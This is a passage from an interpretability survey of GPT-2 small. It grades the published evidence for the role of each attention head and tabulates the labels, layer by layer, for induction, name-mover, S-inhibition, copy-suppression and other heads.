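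The other 61 heads have no published label outside Krzyzanowski's spreadsheet, whose shorthand McCormick found hard to follow. An earlier catalogue, Kissane's *Attention Head Wiki* (2023), probably adds few labels, since Kissane and colleagues cite it for induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, which later studies also cover. Hayes and colleagues wrote a program for every head, and Friedman and colleagues looked for rules in every head, but neither group gave each head a role.

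The figure of 61 is an upper limit, because a study of some other task may have labelled a few of them. Some of the 61 are listed by number in papers that don't describe their function. For example, L5H2, L5H11 and L7H7 rank high in a comparison of weights by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

### Four grades of evidence

Each head's grade depends on its best-supported role. Five kinds of evidence can count: where the head attends, what its weights would make it write, what it writes on actual text, the result of an intervention, and the sparse autoencoder features that depend on it.

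- Measured (1 head): an experiment on a broad sample of ordinary text measured what share of the head's effect the description explains.
- Supported (26 heads): an experiment on a task or on random tokens tested the description, a second kind of evidence agrees with it, and no later test counts against it. It isn't enough that the model does worse without the head, or that the head's effect passed some cutoff. A score on random tokens counts as a test only if the head gives at least half of its attention to the predicted position.
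- Tentative (48 heads): someone has described what the head does, but the evidence doesn't meet the standard for "supported".
- None (69 heads): nobody has published a label (61 heads), or the published finding doesn't describe a role (8 heads). Seven of these eight only favour some bracket token or affect the choice of verb form. The eighth is L7H5, which Krzyzanowski called highly polysemantic.

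Five heads are borderline under these rules. Three only just count as supported: L8H8, because the tests on years and days treated it as part of a group; L10H2, because its ablation lacked a control; and L10H3, because its evidence comes from seven prompts. Two others fall just short. L0H10 matters on the sentences about Mary and John but fails the test on random tokens, and L5H8 takes part in two tasks but is described differently in each. Depending on how these five are judged, between 24 and 29 of the 144 heads have an established role.

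Agreement from an AI system does not count as a second kind of evidence here. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 small, and asked it to work out their roles. Its answers often matched the published ones, but the model showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues.

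### The heads by layer

In the tables, "names" stands for the sentences about Mary and John, and "years", "days", "acronyms", "verbs" and "brackets" stand for the other tasks. "Features" means that Krzyzanowski read the head's top autoencoder features on web text. "Weights" means a calculation from the head's matrices, such as which words they would make it write or how far they overlap with another head's matrices. The last column gives alternative labels and results that count against the main one.

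| Head | Grade | Role | Evidence and texts | Other labels or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | supported | attends to the current token and its copies | attention: random tokens; intervention: names, years | features for "of" |
| L0H3 | supported | attends to the current token | attention: random tokens; intervention: years | |
| L0H4 | tentative | attends to the current token | attention: random tokens, verbs | |
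| L0H5 | supported | attends to the current token and its copies | attention: random tokens; intervention: years; features | |
| L0H8 | tentative | tracks topics | features | "subject-scanner" (verbs) |
| L0H9 | tentative | long-range context | features | |
| L0H10 | tentative | attends to nearby copies of the current token | intervention: names; attention: names, web text | fails on random tokens |
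| L1H0 | tentative | previous token, loosely | intervention and attention: acronyms | "subject-scanner" (verbs) |
| L1H1 | tentative | attends to "and" | attention: verbs | favours one closing bracket |
| L1H4 | none | | output: brackets | favours two closing brackets |
| L1H5 | tentative | succession or pairs | features | |
| L1H8 | tentative | long-range context | features | |
| L1H11 | tentative | attends to the current token | attention: random tokens | |
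| L2H0 | tentative | phrases after "not" or "never" | features | |
| L2H2 | supported | previous token | intervention: names, acronyms; attention: random tokens | |
| L2H3 | tentative | phrases after "both" or "every" | features | |
| L2H5 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | subjects of directions |
| L2H6 | none | | output: brackets | favours one closing bracket |
| L2H7 | tentative | groups of context features | features | |
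| L2H9 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | an entity and what it did |
| L3H0 | supported | attends to earlier copies of the current token | attention: random tokens; intervention: names; features | |
| L3H2 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | subjects of words like "so" |
| L3H6 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | government bodies, extremes |
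| L3H7, L3H8 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | |
| L3H11 | tentative | order, entirety or extremes | features | |

| Head | Grade | Role | Evidence and texts | Other labels or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H5 | tentative | typical or extreme characteristics | features | favours two closing brackets |
| L4H7 | tentative | attends to the current token | attention: random tokens; weights | weak duplicate-token head (features) |
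| L4H11 | supported | previous token | attention: random tokens; intervention: names, acronyms; weights; features | |
| L5H0 | tentative | induction | attention: random tokens | |
| L5H1 | supported | induction on long matches | attention: random tokens, web text; intervention: years; features | |
| L5H3 | none | | output: brackets | favours two closing brackets |
| L5H5 | supported | induction | attention: random tokens, web text; intervention: names, years; features | |
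| L5H6 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens; weights | |
| L5H8 | tentative | induction, loosely | intervention and attention: names | carries a letter forward (acronyms); low score on random tokens |
| L5H9 | tentative | induction, loosely | intervention and attention: names | low score on random tokens |
| L5H10 | tentative | finds a topic and writes related words | features; weights on one sentence | |
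| L6H0 | tentative | attends to the current token or evenly | attention: verbs | |
| L6H3 | tentative | active verbs after a comma | features | favours three closing brackets |
| L6H5 | tentative | phrases about reaching agreement | features | |
| L6H7 | tentative | local context for certain concepts | features | |
| L6H8 | tentative | previous token | attention: random tokens | |
| L6H9 | supported | induction | attention: random tokens; intervention: names, years; features | |
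| L6H11 | tentative | endings of verbs and phrases | features | |
| L7H2 | supported | induction | attention and joint ablation: random tokens; features | |
| L7H3 | supported | S-inhibition | intervention and attention: names | |
| L7H5 | none | | features | some groups, such as family relationships |
| L7H6 | none | | output: brackets | favours four closing brackets |
| L7H8 | tentative | how things are going | features | |
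| L7H9 | supported | S-inhibition | intervention and attention: names | reasoning phrases (features) |
| L7H10 | supported | induction | attention: random tokens; intervention: years; features | |

| Head | Grade | Role | Evidence and texts | Other labels or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H1 | tentative | copies prepositions | features | copies the day (days) |
| L8H5 | tentative | compound phrases ("either A or B") | features | "?" and "!" (weights); favours one closing bracket |
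| L8H6 | supported | S-inhibition | intervention and attention: names | brings in the subject of days (days) |
| L8H8 | supported | information about time and quantity | intervention: years, days; features | |
| L8H10 | supported | S-inhibition | intervention and attention: names; weights | |
| L8H11 | supported | letter mover | intervention and attention: acronyms | fetches the start year (years) |
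| L9H0 | tentative | specific concepts | features | backup name mover (names) |
| L9H1 | supported | next item in a sequence | weights; output: days; features | fetches the start year (years) |
| L9H2 | tentative | completes complex concepts | features | |
| L9H4 | tentative | personal pronouns | weights | |
| L9H6 | supported | name mover | intervention: names; weights; features | |
| L9H7 | tentative | backup name mover | intervention: names | |
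| L9H9 | supported | copies names and letters | intervention: names, acronyms; weights; features | |
| L9H10 | tentative | words that join phrases | features | favours one or two closing brackets |
| L10H0 | supported | name mover | intervention: names; weights | |
| L10H1 | tentative | backup name mover | intervention: names | physical properties (features) |
| L10H2 | supported | copies digits, completes web addresses | ablation: prompts built for each; features | backup name mover (names) |
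| L10H3 | supported | copies the day | ablation and output: days | favours two closing brackets |
| L10H4 | tentative | separators in numbers | features | |
| L10H5 | tentative | counterfactuals and tense | features | favours three closing brackets |
| L10H6 | tentative | official titles | features; weights | backup name mover (names) |
| L10H7 | measured | copy suppression | ablation: ordinary text; weights; intervention: names | "anti-induction" on random tokens |
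| L10H10 | supported | letter mover | intervention: acronyms; weights; features | backup name mover (names) |
| L10H11 | tentative | certain conceptual relationships | features | |
| L11H2 | tentative | attends from a comma to a place name | attention: Wikipedia | backup name mover (names) |
| L11H3 | tentative | long-range context | features; weights | backup name mover (one list) |
| L11H4 | supported | letter mover | intervention: acronyms; features | affects the verb form |
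| L11H6, L11H7 | none | | intervention: verbs | affect the verb form |
| L11H8 | none | | output: brackets | favours one closing bracket |
| L11H9 | tentative | backup name mover | intervention: names | |
| L11H10 | supported | copy suppression | intervention: names; weights | |

Of the 27 heads with an established role, 19 are in layers 6 to 11. This is partly because studies of single tasks start from the prediction and work backwards, so they find the heads nearest the output first. Layer 4 has nine heads with no label, while layer 10 has two.

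L5H1 and L5H5 come closest to joining L10H7 in the top grade. Besides running the tests described earlier, Kissane and colleagues took a random sample of text like the model's training data and kept the cases where either head attended strongly to some token (0.3 or more in their chart). In those cases, L5H1 mostly followed long matches and L5H5 mostly followed one-token matches. This shows what the heads do when they attend strongly, but not what share of their effect on the predictions comes from induction.

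### How the count depends on the rule

| Rule | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect measured on ordinary text | 1 | 1% |
| A test and a second kind of evidence | 27 | 19% |
| One test is enough | 30 | 21% |
| Classes used by Yamagiwa and colleagues | 36 | 25% |
| The same, plus their top ten identity heads | 41 | 28% |
| Any published description | 75 | 52% |
| Any published finding about the head | 83 | 58% |

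Requiring only one kind of evidence would add only L0H4, L1H11 and L3H7 to the count. Each gives at least half of its attention to the predicted position on random tokens.

The 36 heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues count consist of 24 that Wang and colleagues had labelled, L0H5, and 11 added under the top-ten rule. The total would be 31 with a top-five cutoff, or 29 if a new head had to give half of its attention to the predicted position. Yamagiwa and colleagues also scored "identity heads", which attend from each token to itself, but left them out of the 36. Including them would give 41, because five of the ten highest scorers (L0H3, L0H4, L0H10, L1H11 and L4H7) have no other class on their list.

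Lists of similar length can also contain different heads. Only 21 of the 36 are among the 27 with an established role, and the other 15 are mostly weak previous-token heads and backup name movers. The list of 36 also omits L9H1, the successor head, because it stands out in neither the names task nor the random-token scores.

Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head a single class, though they acknowledge that many heads have several functions. They also used their measure of overlap to check whether heads in the same class have similar weights. A pair from the same class overlapped more than a pair from different classes about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the classes correspond loosely to similarities in the weights.

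Krzyzanowski counts 14, 22 or 26 heads with one or two roles, depending on how strictly one judges their features, but these counts don't show whether anyone has tested those roles. Of the 13 heads starred in his published lists, only six have an established role: L4H11, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10, L9H9 and L10H10. The other seven, including L8H1, whose features involve prepositions, have consistent sets of features, but their roles are untested.

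### Heads with more than one label

Two labels for a head conflict if they describe incompatible behaviour on the same text. Most pairs in the tables don't conflict, because each label comes from a different kind of text. It is harder to tell whether one broader rule would predict both behaviours.

**L7H9** probably has several roles. It is an S-inhibition head on the names sentences, but its features on web text mostly concern reasoning. Both labels can be right, and no obvious rule connects them. Running the layer 7 autoencoder on the names sentences would show whether the reasoning features are active at "to". If they are, the "reasoning" label may be too narrow a description of one behaviour. A negative result would be less clear, because the autoencoder loses some of the information the task needs.

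**L10H10** looks more like a head with one broad role. It is a backup name mover, a letter mover in acronyms and, judging by its features, a head that completes capital letters. In all three cases it could be copying a capitalised token, or just the capital letter, from earlier in the text. A version of the names task with lower-case answers would show whether L10H10 copies only capitalised text or anything it attends to.

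The evidence for a broad copying role is stronger for **L9H9**, which moves names and letters and scores fairly high on induction. Kissane and colleagues found that L9H9 and L9H6 contribute most to the features that predict a name seen earlier in the text. Wang found that the weights also link both heads to the strongest induction heads.

**L10H2** has at least two roles if its ablation results hold up, because copying explains its effect on names and digits but not its effect on web addresses.

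The labels for **L11H3** seem to conflict, probably because of an error in a list, and the backup name mover label is the one to drop. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the head as a backup name mover in place of L9H0, which is in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They credit the list to a figure in Wang and colleagues' paper, so either that figure differs from the final circuit or someone miscopied a head. The features suggest that L11H3 tracks long-range context. The weights fit this, since many earlier heads write to the space L11H3 reads its values from, as expected of a head that gathers context.

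Comparing studies makes the description of some heads firmer. **L8H8** helps fetch the start year, helps bring in the subject of days, and has features for comparisons of quantity or time. These findings come from three separate studies, and all fit the description "information about time and quantity". **L0H3** helps encode the start year in the study of years, which doesn't explain its role. Its identity score of 0.966 provides an explanation. The prompts in that study differ only in the year's last two digits, so a layer 0 head that reads the current token would pass on exactly the information that changed.

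The identity scores also help explain **L3H2** and **L3H6**, whose features only partly fit a previous-token head. On random tokens, the previous and current tokens together get about 60% of L3H2's attention and 52% of L3H6's. Both heads may simply attend to these two tokens, in which case the features describe the phrases the tokens form.

The role of **L4H7** is less clear. Its features suggested a weak duplicate-token head, while Yamagiwa and colleagues call it an identity head based on a score of 0.358, the highest outside the first two layers. Both labels could fit a head that attends to tokens identical to the current one. But L4H7 is not among the ten best heads at finding a copy 100 tokens back, so it would have to attend more to nearby copies, as L0H10 seems to. Its weights overlap with those of many earlier and later heads, which suggests that it relays information. Yamagiwa and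 colleagues point out that the residual stream already carries information between layers, so it isn't clear what L4H7 adds.

The untested labels for **L10H6** agree, but this does not establish its role. Its features concern official titles, and the words closest to what its weights write are mostly about politics. Since a name often follows a title, its part as a backup name mover might belong to the same role. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried to confirm such readings by adding up the tokens that each head favours across OpenWebText, but the results had no clear meaning. They think this is because most contexts have nothing to do with a head's characteristic words.

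Three methods suggest different roles for **L8H5**. Its features point to phrases like "either A or B", its weights to question and exclamation marks, and its outputs on code to a single closing bracket. All three involve marking where a phrase or clause ends, so they might be related, but nobody has tested that or any of the three labels.
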